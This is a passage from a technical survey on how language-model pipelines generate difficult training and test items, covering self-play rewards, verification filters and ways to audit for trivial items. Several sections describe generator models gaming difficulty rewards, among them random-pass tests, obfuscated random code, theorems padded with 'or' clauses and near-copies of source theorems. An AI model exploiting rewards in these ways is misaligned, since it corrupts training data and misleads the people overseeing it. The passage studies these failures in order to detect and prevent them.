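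A third change told the challenger to treat a question as too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the specific paper. This discourages generic questions. But the solvers in the test never read the paper, so if the challenger follows the instruction literally, the strong solver can answer only if it already knows the paper. The instruction could easily lead to more of the questions about specific numbers that the researchers wanted to avoid. A fourth change, stricter rules against giving away the answer in the context, is more clearly an improvement.

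The rate also depends on the set-up. The optimiser's rule was looser than the one described earlier, since it allowed the weak solver to average up to 65% and required only 60% from the strong one. Meta's *Autodata* announcement of April 2026 reported the rise as 12.8% to 42.4%. The later paper reports it as 62.1% to 79.6%, under a limit of six hours per session. Both report 126 accepted changes out of 233. If they describe the same optimisation, as the matching counts suggest, the optimised prompts scored lower in the announcement's set-up (42.4%) than the original prompts did in the paper's (62.1%).

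Before a higher acceptance rate counts as better items, a builder would need further evidence:

| Evidence | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| New attempts by both solvers on the accepted items | Items that passed by luck |
| Attempts by solvers that played no part in selection | Items fitted to one pair of solvers |
| A validity review by people who don't know which prompts produced an item | Gaps caused by unfair rubrics or missing information |
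| A check for near-copies and repeated question types | One successful formula used many times |
| Equal-sized training runs on items from the old and new prompts | Changes in format or grading with no benefit to a learner |

The training runs in *Autodata* compare the loop with ordinary prompting. None of them uses questions from the optimised prompts, so they don't fill this gap.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis*, set a stricter condition for changing a pipeline. They adopt new prompts and procedures only if a fixed solver's accuracy falls, the share of valid items doesn't, and the extra cost stays within a limit, such as 30% for a 20% gain in difficulty. The optimiser can't change how the verifier works. They then trained a small model on the resulting items, and its average on four outside benchmarks rose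 from 58.4% to 62.7%, compared with 59.5% for the best other dataset they tried. The training result is important because false difficulty can still account for some of the fall in a fixed solver's accuracy.

A check for copies is also worthwhile. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models each had 45 minutes to turn an existing agent task into a new one that a target model would solve between one and four times out of six. Only 14.6% to 25.0% of each model's tasks fell in that range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest share but the lowest overall score, because seven of its 12 tasks in the range had a disqualifying defect. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to match the original task's difficulty is to stay close to the original.

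When one of the models, Kimi K3, had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 out of 1, and the cost of each usable task stayed at about $12. The extra time gave it more chances to run the target model on a draft and adjust the difficulty. Acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare unless the generators had the same amount of time.

### A difficulty check with one solver

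*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls difficulty without a strong solver. Its pipeline writes tasks that require Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and templates that an agent can load. One fixed solver, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attempts each task five times with the relevant skills available. If three or more attempts earn full credit, the task goes back for repair. A controller reads the attempts, identifies any shortcuts and suggests how to make the task more demanding. The revised task must then pass every check again, because a change that adds difficulty can also break the task.

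With five attempts, the check reliably rejects very easy tasks but is less reliable near the limit. A task that the solver completes 80% of the time passes about 6% of the time, while one that it completes half the time passes 50% of the time. A task that the solver never completes always passes, so other checks have to reject broken tasks. The pipeline runs the reference solution in a clean workspace and requires it to earn full credit, and a language model checks that the instructions are clear and sufficient.

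The pipeline also runs each task once with the skills and once without them, and requires a higher score with them. This is also a gap rule, but the two solvers differ only in whether they have the skill the task is meant to test. That makes the gap easier to interpret than one between a small and a large model, which differ in knowledge, reasoning and much else. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, though, because a solver that passes a task half the time with or without the skill will still score higher with it one time in four.

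In Tan and colleagues' main comparison, training on verified solutions to 4,000 tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on each of the four benchmarks, while training on a comparable set without verification or repair lowered it on all four. The unverified set lacked the validity checks, the screening of solutions, and the difficulty check, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from returning easy tasks for repair.

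## Training a generator to write hard items

Sending an easy item back for repair improves that item but does not change the generator. Training the generator can make its first drafts harder. If the training rewarded only validity, the generator would shift towards easy items. A reward for difficulty removes that incentive, although generators have found ways to exploit difficulty rewards too.

### Rewarding items that a solver sometimes gets right

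In self-play, a generator writes items and a solver attempts them. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the generator earns reward for items of suitable difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model plays both roles and learns from tasks that it sets itself, with no outside data. Other systems use two models, and some train only the generator. (Papers on self-play usually call the generator a proposer, challenger or conjecturer.)

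*CompassPlay* (2026) gives the common form of the generator's reward, where s is the solve rate:

R = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and R = 0 otherwise

The generator gets no reward for a trivial item, which every attempt solves, or for an item that every attempt fails, either because it is impossible or because its reference answer is wrong and no solver reproduces it. Between these extremes, harder items get a higher reward. *More* (2026) also multiplies the reward by the result of a validity check, so an invalid item gets no reward whatever its solve rate.

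The solver makes only a few attempts, often eight, so luck affects the reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward over n attempts is:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The subtracted term is the chance that all n attempts fail, in which case the item earns 0 instead of 1. With eight attempts, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average reward |
|---|---|
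| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 0% | 0 |

The best item is therefore one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver succeeds less often, the average reward falls because all eight attempts are more likely to fail.

A falsely difficult item can receive as much reward as a truly difficult one if some attempts happen to match the reference answer. Suppose a question has two equally natural readings and the reference answer fits only one. A solver that picks a reading at random succeeds half the time, and the item receives a reward of about 0.50.

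### A reward for search effort

A solve rate also changes as the solver learns, so an item that earns a high reward early in training may earn nothing later. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring difficulty with a conventional program that never changes. Its trained generators, called OptiScribe, write optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers or yes-or-no decisions. In one type, facility location, the solver must choose which depots to open and how much each should ship to each customer to minimise the total cost.

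The program, SCIP, first ignores the whole-number requirement, which gives an optimistic bound on the cost. It then adds constraints called cuts, which tighten the bound without excluding the best whole-number solution. If a gap remains between the bound and the true optimum, SCIP splits the problem into cases and searches through them. Each case is a node, so a problem that takes many nodes is hard for SCIP.

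Singla and colleagues turn these measurements into a reward:

R = V × (0.70 × hardness + 0.15 × size + 0.15 × diversity)

hardness = 0.25 × gap term + 0.75 × node term

The gap term is the gap left after cuts, as a share of the optimum, divided by 10%. The node term is the logarithm of the number of nodes divided by the logarithm of 5,000. Neither term can exceed 1. The size term is 1 when the problem has the requested number of variables and falls as the actual number moves away from it, so a generator gains less by writing bigger problems. The diversity term ranks the valid problems in a group by how unusual their structure is, and it averages 0.5. If all the problems have the same structure, each gets 0.5, so the term can't penalise a generator that writes only one kind of problem.

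V is the validity gate, which is either 1 or 0. To pass, a problem must match the requested type, and SCIP must find a finite optimum. The gate also rejects several sources of false difficulty, such as continuous variables with no upper limit and coefficients that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

With the size on target and a diversity score of 0.5, three problems would earn these rewards:

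| Problem | Node term | Gap term | Hardness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and SCIP solves it at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Valid, with 500 nodes and a 4% gap | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.678 |
| Invalid | – | – | – | 0 |

Unlike the solve-rate reward, this one gives a trivial item something for having the right size and an average structure.

### When a hard item is worth the risk

Because a trivial item earns something and an invalid one earns nothing, the generator has a safe option. As an illustration, suppose it can always write the easy problem in the table correctly, but its attempts at the hard problem come out valid only with probability q. The easy problem earns 0.225 every time, and the hard one earns 0.678q on average. The hard problem is the better choice when:

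q > 0.225 / 0.678 ≈ 0.33

A generator should therefore attempt the hard item only if it succeeds more than about a third of the time. Under a reward for validity alone, the hard item would never be the better choice. Singla and colleagues also trained a variant that dropped the diversity term and moved its weight to hardness. In that variant, the easy item earns 0.15 and the hard one about 0.70, so the break-even success rate falls to about 21%.

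The training method changes this calculation. Singla and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Here a group is 64 problems the generator writes from the same prompt.

Suppose 63 of the 64 problems are the easy one and the other is an attempt at the hard one. If the attempt succeeds, its reward is far above the average. But the attempt is the only source of variation in the group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the margin. The normalised score is about +7.9 if the attempt succeeds and about −7.9 if it fails, however large the reward for success. The hard problem is therefore worth attempting only if it succeeds more than half the time.

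If half the group attempts the hard problem, one result barely changes the standard deviation, and the break-even point returns to roughly a third. In real groups the rewards also vary for other reasons, so the break-even point for a lone attempt would be between a third and a half. Normalisation would therefore discourage hard items most when the generator seldom tries them, which may well be early in training.

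*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that in groups of two, GRPO's normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies predictions of random outcomes and finds that dividing by the standard deviation biases the comparison, while only subtracting the average keeps it proportional to the true advantage. In the example with the easy and hard problems, the break-even point without the division would again be a third for any mix.

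### Results, and solvers that played no part in training

Singla and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B on problems with up to 225 variables, then compared it with the untrained model on the same prompts. The table shows the median number of SCIP nodes and the share of outputs that were feasible problems, before and after training. In max-cut, the second problem type, the goal is to find the most valuable way to divide the points of a network into two groups.

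| Variables | Facility location, nodes | Facility location, feasible | Max-cut, nodes | Max-cut, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111–170 | 22 → 109 | 72.7% → 91.8% | 41 → 142 | 85.9% → 89.1% |
| 171–225 | 224 → 391 | 86.7% → 96.5% | 81 → 364 | 91.8% → 89.8% |
| 226–350 | 293 → 710 | 82.0% → 94.9% | 423 → 1,002 | 95.3% → 96.1% |
| 351–500 | 420 → 1,014 | 75.8% → 84.4% | 1,350 → 2,578 | 97.3% → 76.6% |

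For facility location, difficulty and feasibility rose together at every size, including sizes the model had not trained on. This is the good kind of rise in acceptance rate, where the generator learns to write hard items more carefully. Feasibility fell sharply for the largest max-cut problems, mostly because the model left outputs unfinished.

Even after training, problems about packing items into several knapsacks stayed easy for every model. Gemma had to start training on small problems. When its training began with problems of 171–225 variables, more and more outputs hit the length limit and scored zero, and Singla and colleagues stopped the run after 47 of 61 updates. They trained each version only once, so the size of the gains could vary between runs.

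A generator trained on SCIP's effort might learn to write problems that are hard only for SCIP. To test this, Singla and colleagues solved the finished problems again with two other solvers, HiGHS and Gurobi. The trained model's problems still had the highest median node count at every size, except for the smallest facility location problems under Gurobi, where each model's median problem needed no search.

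Measuring difficulty after cuts seems to matter. In a separate run, Singla and colleagues used HiGHS as the training solver and measured difficulty before cuts. The resulting problems had loosely written constraints, and 67% to 95% of the variables had no upper limit. HiGHS solved at most 6% of these problems without a search, while SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and just over half. When the researchers turned off SCIP's cuts, its node count rose by a median factor of eight to ten. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how the problems were written, and a better solver could remove it. The run also used a different prompt, so the reward may not be the only cause.

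In MathConstraint, search effort predicted language models' failures poorly. This matters less for Singla and colleagues, because they want problems for testing and tuning optimisation software, and the software's effort is close to the quantity they care about.

### An item that no solver can learn to answer

A generator can earn a solve-rate reward with items decided by chance, and counting attempts more carefully does not prevent this. Suppose an item asks the solver to guess a hidden coin flip, and the grader flips a new coin for each attempt. Every solver, however capable, is right half the time, so the item earns about 0.50 under the common reward. If the item asks for two flips, the solve rate is 25% and the reward is 0.65, nearly the maximum for eight attempts. The generator can keep submitting the same item, although the solver learns nothing from it.

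*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loophole in a system where one model both plants and repairs software bugs. As generator, the model breaks the code in a working repository and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As solver, it sees the missing tests and has to make them pass. The generator's reward is −1 for a bug that fails the validity checks, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that repair the bug.

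For valid bugs, this reward is the common reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the same solve rate is best. Wei and colleagues put that rate at around 0.2 for eight attempts, and the formula gives 0.26, where the average reward is 0.37. By the earlier break-even calculation, using rewards before normalisation, a bug of ideal difficulty is better than a trivial one if it passes the checks more than about 15% of the time.

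Wei and colleagues call a generator that can hold the solver at the ideal rate a "dominant" challenger. The simplest way to do this is to write a test that passes answers at random. A builder could catch this by grading the same answer several times and rejecting the item if the verdict changes. But the test could compute its verdict from the exact text of the answer, so that identical answers always get the same verdict while different ones pass or fail unpredictably. Grading several correct answers with different wording, as recommended earlier for every item, would expose most such tests.

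The generator could also leave the tests alone and add the random behaviour to the code itself, then obscure the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find the change. This case is harder to prevent, and Wei and colleagues see no obvious way to rule it out when the generator can write arbitrary code. They present these strategies as theoretical possibilities and do not report that their model used them.

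They also describe a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which needs less freedom. It finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. The challenger can also chain ordinary tasks together. If the solver completes each of five tasks 76% of the time, it completes all five about 25% of the time, even if none of the tasks is interesting.

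Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, found a similar narrowing in practice. They trained a generator of coding puzzles using a small classifier instead of running the solver during training. The classifier read a frozen model's internal activations and predicted whether the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. The share of puzzles that met this target rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, compared with 14.0% in a single run that used live solver attempts. But about 74% of the new puzzles were about sorting and ordering, while the most common topic before training had accounted for 32%. Using the lower score from two classifiers reduced the 74% only to 69%, and the share of puzzles at the target difficulty fell to 17.3%.

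### How much the difficulty reward contributed

Self-play raised the software model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the model stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written issues. But when Wei and colleagues replaced the solve-rate reward with one that gave +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the results were almost as good.

They suggest that a solve rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy a signal, and that the generator can learn little from a single number about what made the bug hard. The validity checks may be another reason, since rewarding the generator for passing them already excludes many trivial bugs. The checks require a minimum number of changed files and failing tests, and every changed file has to contribute to the bug.

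When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these bugs gave the worst results of the three prompts tested. Results were better when the prompt asked the model to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when bugs that undid past changes to the repository were mixed in.

Wei and colleagues recommend basing items on a large, varied body of real-world material and limiting how far training moves the generator from its original instructions. The limit leaves the reward exploitable but is meant to stop training before the generator learns to exploit it.

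### Theorems that grew longer and less useful

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play run long enough for the generator to deteriorate. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter model, tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the generator wrote a related but simpler one for practice. The generator's reward was 1 minus the solve rate on the practice theorem, or zero if the solver never succeeded or if the solve rate was among the highest 30% in the batch.

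After about 4 million attempted proofs, the generator was producing far more solvable practice theorems, but progress on the original theorems did not speed up as much. The share of practice theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or" had risen from a low level to nearly 100%, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Such a theorem is true if any one alternative is true, so part of the work is probably finding which one to prove. The average conclusion of a practice theorem had also become almost ten times as long as that of an original theorem.

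To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a copy of the initial model with some extra training in the output format. The guide scored each practice theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved theorem, and the generator's reward was the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the guide, conclusion length and the use of "or" stayed close to the original theorems throughout. The generators trained with and without the guide started from the same model and targets and differed only in their reward, so the comparison is good evidence that training on the difficulty reward caused the drift. The drift therefore counts as learned gaming.

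The guide helped the solver less than the difference in the theorems might suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove. The estimates were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is only a little larger than the method's uncertainty. But the version with the guide was ahead at every point in the actual runs.

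Self-play without the guide kept most of its gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained the solver only on the original theorems. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the generator the unsolved theorems, the gain disappeared, although the generator still wrote many problems that were difficult for the solver. Basing each problem on an unsolved theorem therefore seems to have mattered more than judging the finished problem.

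They also tried an untrained generator, which avoids the drift. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that this fixed generator could write. The results were worse than with a trained generator and no guide, so training the generator is useful even with an imperfect reward.

Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced and used their own judgement to change the guide's instructions so that it penalised the faults they saw. A guide that never changes may miss faults that appear later, and the researchers expect harder problems to require one that learns.

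The solver's training can also leave the generator with almost no reward. With another training method, the solver began giving nearly the same answer on every attempt. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the difficulty reward was almost always zero and the generator had little to learn from.

### What a data filter can prevent

*Survive or Collapse* tests whether a better reward can make up for letting bad items into training. Its generator writes short Python programs, and its solver predicts what they print. A filter admits a program only if it runs and prints the same output twice. The experiment also varies the reward. The solver is rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers, and the generator's difficulty score uses either the true output or the output the generator claimed.

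The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single whole number. The table shows accuracy late in training. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Generator's score uses | Solver earns reward for | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Small language, filter on | Small language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
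| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | Not tested | 0.6% | Not tested | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

In Python, every version with the filter improved and every version without it collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement collapsed because it learned to repeat the same answer, right or wrong. A solver rewarded for the true output collapsed because the generator began to write programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the system, so there was no stable answer to learn. The generator could not write such programs in the small language, where a solver rewarded for the true output stayed close to its starting accuracy without the filter.

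When the filter admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new tasks of the same kind hardly changed. Accuracy on new tasks was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of these programs, then fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. A builder who monitors only test scores could therefore miss the early warning from the widening gap.

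The conclusion that no reward can replace the filter is broader than the experiment supports. *Survive or Collapse* defines the generator's reward as 1 minus the solve rate, with no exception for tasks that the solver never completes, so a program with an unpredictable output could earn the full reward. The common reward makes that exception and would give such a program nothing. Testing that reward without filtering would help show whether a reward can replace the filter.

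The filter keeps training stable but does not make it productive. Late in the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training pool, and learning eventually stalled. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this low rate to the limited range of difficulty that suits the solver and suggests occasionally adding outside tasks. Bailey and colleagues' generator similarly drifted towards useless theorems, even though a proof checker verified every solution.

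### Rewarding items that teach the right things

Two items with the same solve rate can differ in how much a solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the generator based on the direction in which an item would change the solver. The gradient for a solved problem shows how to adjust the solver's parameters to make the correct solution more likely. The method computes one gradient for the generator's item and another for a set of reference problems that represent the skills the builder wants. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Only items with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 are eligible.

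In coding self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. Average scores over three runs were:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, and generator with the difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver, and generator with the gradient reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward helped somewhat with coding but not with mathematics, consistent with the weak effect Wei and colleagues found. The gradient reward did better on both, though its advantage in mathematics is uncertain because the three runs varied by almost three points. It also used 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, which the difficulty reward did not, and each training step took about a third longer. With equal computing time, its lead shrank to about one point in coding and less than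 one in mathematics.

The generator also found a shortcut to this reward. In a second experiment, on the 3,323 theorems from Bailey and colleagues, the generator was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to submit the same theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible items were close copies of the theorem in the prompt, and many differed only in the names of the theorem or its variables. Under the difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

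*CompassPlay* fixes this by multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero as the item's wording approaches the original's. Copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. With the novelty factor, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward alone, and used 40% less computing time. After 150 iterations, it had proved 2,031 theorems with the factor and 2,010 without it. Each total comes from a single run, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a higher final score. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, which suggests that the gradient supplied useful information once copying was no longer rewarded.

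## Auditing a finished set for trivial items

*CompassPlay* counted near-copies throughout training and so found that its generator was copying the source theorems. Someone who inherits a finished set has only the items and whatever logs the pipeline kept. An audit can start with the logs and go on to simple baselines, new solvers, planted items and expert readers. The early steps only raise suspicions, because every warning sign in a log also has an innocent explanation.

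### Warning signs in the logs

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and solve rates rise together | The generator is learning to write valid items first, or the solver has improved | Count the valid hard items per 1,000 drafts, with a solver that never changes |
| Items get shorter | The generator is dropping padding | Give the same solvers short and long items written for the same brief |
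| A few templates dominate | The brief is narrow | Compare the accepted items with the first drafts, and run one item's solution on the others |
| Retries simplify the rejected draft | The retry removed a detail that caused errors but tested nothing | Correct the rejected draft by hand and give both versions to the same solvers |

The first sign is the most likely to mislead. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, the share of valid integration problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2% over the first 50 training steps, and the solve rate on the valid ones rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. An auditor who stopped there might have suspected gaming, but by step 200 validity had reached 75.5% and the solve rate had fallen to 17.6%. Valid problems that the solver got right at most 30% of the time grew from 27.5% of all drafts at step 50 to 58.5% at step 200. The generator's reward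 was higher for harder problems, so training still favored making problems harder once it could write valid ones.

*KnowRL* (2025) describes a model that earned reward when judgements of its tasks agreed. Researchers who read some of the tasks between training rounds found overly simple and overly complex ones, with keywords and phrasing that tended to produce agreement. This is a good reason to read a few tasks from every round.

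If the solver trains alongside the generator, the solve rate can also rise because the solver improves. An auditor should ignore the solve rates logged during such a run and score saved items from each checkpoint with the same frozen model.

The size of items is informative only alongside their solve rates. In the integration study, the average valid problem grew from 24 to 44 symbols and operations over three rounds. In the first round, problems based on hard seeds had an average size of 32 and a solve rate of 7.3%, while those based on easy seeds had an average size of 18 and a solve rate of 22.2%. Shrinking problems would therefore have been a bad sign in that study. In *Autodata*, however, the legal questions became shorter as the pipeline made them more suitable for training.

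*G-Zero* (2026) offers a convenient measure of repeated templates. It penalises each generated question by the share of the batch that falls in the same cluster of similar questions. A builder can log the average penalty over a batch, which equals the sum of the squared cluster shares. For 100 questions that all differ, the average is 0.01. If 60 of them share a template and the other 40 all differ, it is about 0.36. *G-Zero* measures similarity by overlapping wording, so it could miss one template retold as several stories. Running the first item's program on the others would catch that.

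Retries are easiest to judge if the pipeline records what each one changed. *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, traces a failure to the environment, the reference solution, the tests or the instructions, and repairs only that part. It discards a task that still fails after five repairs. A log of these repairs makes it easy to spot a retry that rewrote the instructions when the fault was in the tests. If a pipeline redrafts the whole task, auditors need to compare outcomes instead. For example, *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) recovered 721 tasks that had failed their first check. Comparing their solve rates with those of tasks that passed the first time would suggest whether repair made tasks easier.

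### Three cheap baselines

The first baseline gives the same answer to every item. On open-ended items, this repeats the constant-answer check for faulty graders. On yes-or-no or multiple-choice items, some constant answer is always right for part of the set, so the score describes only the set as a whole. The score is also a minimum to compare other scores against, as the score of the program that always answers "no solution" was for MathConstraint.

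The second baseline hides part of the item, such as the passage in a reading question, the data file in an analysis task or the question above a list of options. If a solver still does much better than chance, it is using something other than the skill in the brief. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known precedent in human-written data. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues exposed systematic patterns that crowd workers had left in two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, and generators probably leave patterns too.

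The third baseline is a small model that attempts each item several times. An item it solves eight times out of eight is worth reading, though an item with a true solve rate of 70% will get that result about 6% of the time. With fewer attempts, the flag is much weaker. In the skill-graph study, one model attempted each of 3,560 generated tasks three times. It never solved 38% of them and solved 37% once or twice, which leaves about 25% that it solved every time. A task with a true solve rate of 70% has a 34% chance of being solved all three times.

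The baselines show which items to read first, but they don't prove whether an item is trivial. A small model may solve an item because it has the skill being tested, and it can fail a trivial item that is disguised, such as the free-square count presented as a long story about stocktaking.

### New solvers and planted items

The generator may have adapted to the pipeline's own solvers and checks, so the audit needs different ones, such as the two outside programs that Singla and colleagues used. If a language model validated the items, using a program or a judge from another company is more informative than running the same judge again.

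A new validator can share the old one's blind spots, and planted items test for this directly. The auditor mixes items of known quality into the stream of drafts and counts how many pass. Three kinds are useful:

- **Trivial items**, made by stating the answer in the problem, supplying a helper function that computes it, or asking only for the first step.
- **Invalid items**, made by changing the reference answer or deleting a necessary condition.
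- **Sound, hard items**, which experts have already checked.

The third kind exposes a validator that rejects everything. Making the planted items by editing the generator's own items helps keep their style from giving them away.

The results also give a rough estimate of the share of trivial items in the finished set. Suppose 30% of the drafts are trivial, and the validator accepts 20% of the planted trivial items and 60% of everything else. Accepted trivial items are then 6% of all drafts, and other accepted items are 42%, so 12.5% of the accepted set is trivial. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted items resemble the trivial items the generator actually writes.

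Planted cases become less useful if the pipeline can learn from them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates computer-use tasks and guards against this problem when it tests their graders. Each grader must give 0 to the untouched starting state, 1 to a successful state and less than 1 to every deliberately wrong state. When a grader fails, the pipeline sends the evidence only to the model that writes graders, then tests the new version on freshly generated states. It allows two such repairs before discarding the task. An auditor should likewise write new planted items for each audit and keep the results away from the generator.

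### What a blind sample can rule out

No baseline can settle whether an item tests what its brief asked for. Experts have to read some of the items, and a random sample limits how many. If a share p of the set is trivial, the chance that n random inspections find at least one trivial item is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Trivial share of the set | Chance that 30 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
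|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Inspecting 30 items is enough to detect a serious problem but not to show that the set is clean. If none is trivial, the trivial share of the full set could still be as high as 9.5% (the 95% upper limit). If three are trivial, the share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every trivial item they read. If they miss 30% of them, the chance of finding at least one when 10% of the set is trivial drops from 96% to 89%. Planting a few trivial items in the reviewers' sample would show how many they miss.

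*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), which adds distracting material to existing agent tasks, is a good model for the procedure. It randomly samples 30 accepted variants for each combination of its six benchmarks and two kinds of noise, so the calculation above holds for each combination separately. Three people judge each variant independently, without seeing the model reviewers' verdicts or any agent's result. The human reviewers came from the research team, however, and an outside panel would be more persuasive.

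The reviewers in that audit judged whether the original task was still intact, which checks an item's validity but not whether it is trivial. To find trivial items, reviewers should solve each item first, write down what they had to do, and only then see the brief. A reader who only compares texts, as the students who checked P2NPCBench did, could easily miss a shortcut.

Agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Zheng and Liu had two raters check 150 generated items for fatal flaws. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the 146 items that both completed. Five items were flagged by at least one rater, and these figures imply that only one was flagged by both. Most of the agreement concerned items that neither rater found faulty, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.32 out of 1. Agreement on five-point scales for qualities such as ambiguity and solvability was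 also low. For triviality too, a yes-or-no question with a written definition is probably safer than a scale, with a third reader to settle disagreements.

Some builders read every item. For *SkillGenBench* (2026), people inspected 678 generated tasks that had already passed an automatic screen for difficulty and reliability, and kept 187 (27.6%). "Too easy" was one of many grounds for rejection, so the figure doesn't measure triviality, but it suggests how many unsuitable tasks can pass a reasonable automatic screen.

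### Locating the cause with four sets

Once an audit has found trivial items, the remedy depends on which of the four routes produced them. An experiment can separate the routes by giving the same frozen solvers four sets of items, all written for the same briefs. Each set needs its own comparison. The solve rates here are invented:

| Set | Solve rate | Comparison | Solve rate | Route that the gap measures |
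|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first drafts | 45% | Human-written items | 40% | Default |
| First drafts that passed the filter | 60% | All first drafts | 45% | Selection |
| Drafts revised after feedback | 65% | The same drafts revised after random feedback | 35% | Adaptation within a run |
| First drafts from the trained generator | 75% | First drafts from a copy trained on randomly chosen drafts | 47% | Training on acceptance |

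For the third row, the experimenter takes each draft the validator rejected and sends it back twice, once with the real reasons for the rejection and once with the reasons given for another item. For the fourth row, the trained generator's drafts must not be filtered, because filtering would mix the effect of selection with the effect of training.

In this design, invalid drafts would make the unfiltered set look harder than it is, because solvers can get an easy item wrong when it is faulty. Dropping these drafts would repeat the filter's selection and hide its effect, so someone has to correct the faults in each set, without changing what the items ask, before the solvers attempt them. If correcting every faulty item is too much work, a random sample from each set is enough.

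With 200 items in each set and one attempt at each, the standard error of a difference is about five percentage points. The invented gaps for selection, adaptation and training would be clear, but the five-point gap for default could be due to chance. Solve rate measures triviality only indirectly, so it makes sense to have the blind reviewers classify a sample from each set as well.

### What "Who Guards the Benchmarks?" finds

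Reading items is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. In a single call, the model examines each part, looks for contradictions between them and lists its findings with evidence, a severity and a confidence score. BenchGuard also runs simple programmed checks. In one faulty task it found, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another.

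On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the original authors confirmed 12 defects that the audits had found, but that count doesn't measure how many the audits missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly (83.3%), and the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

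It also produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched no expert revision even partly. The researchers sorted them as follows:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaints about grading, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
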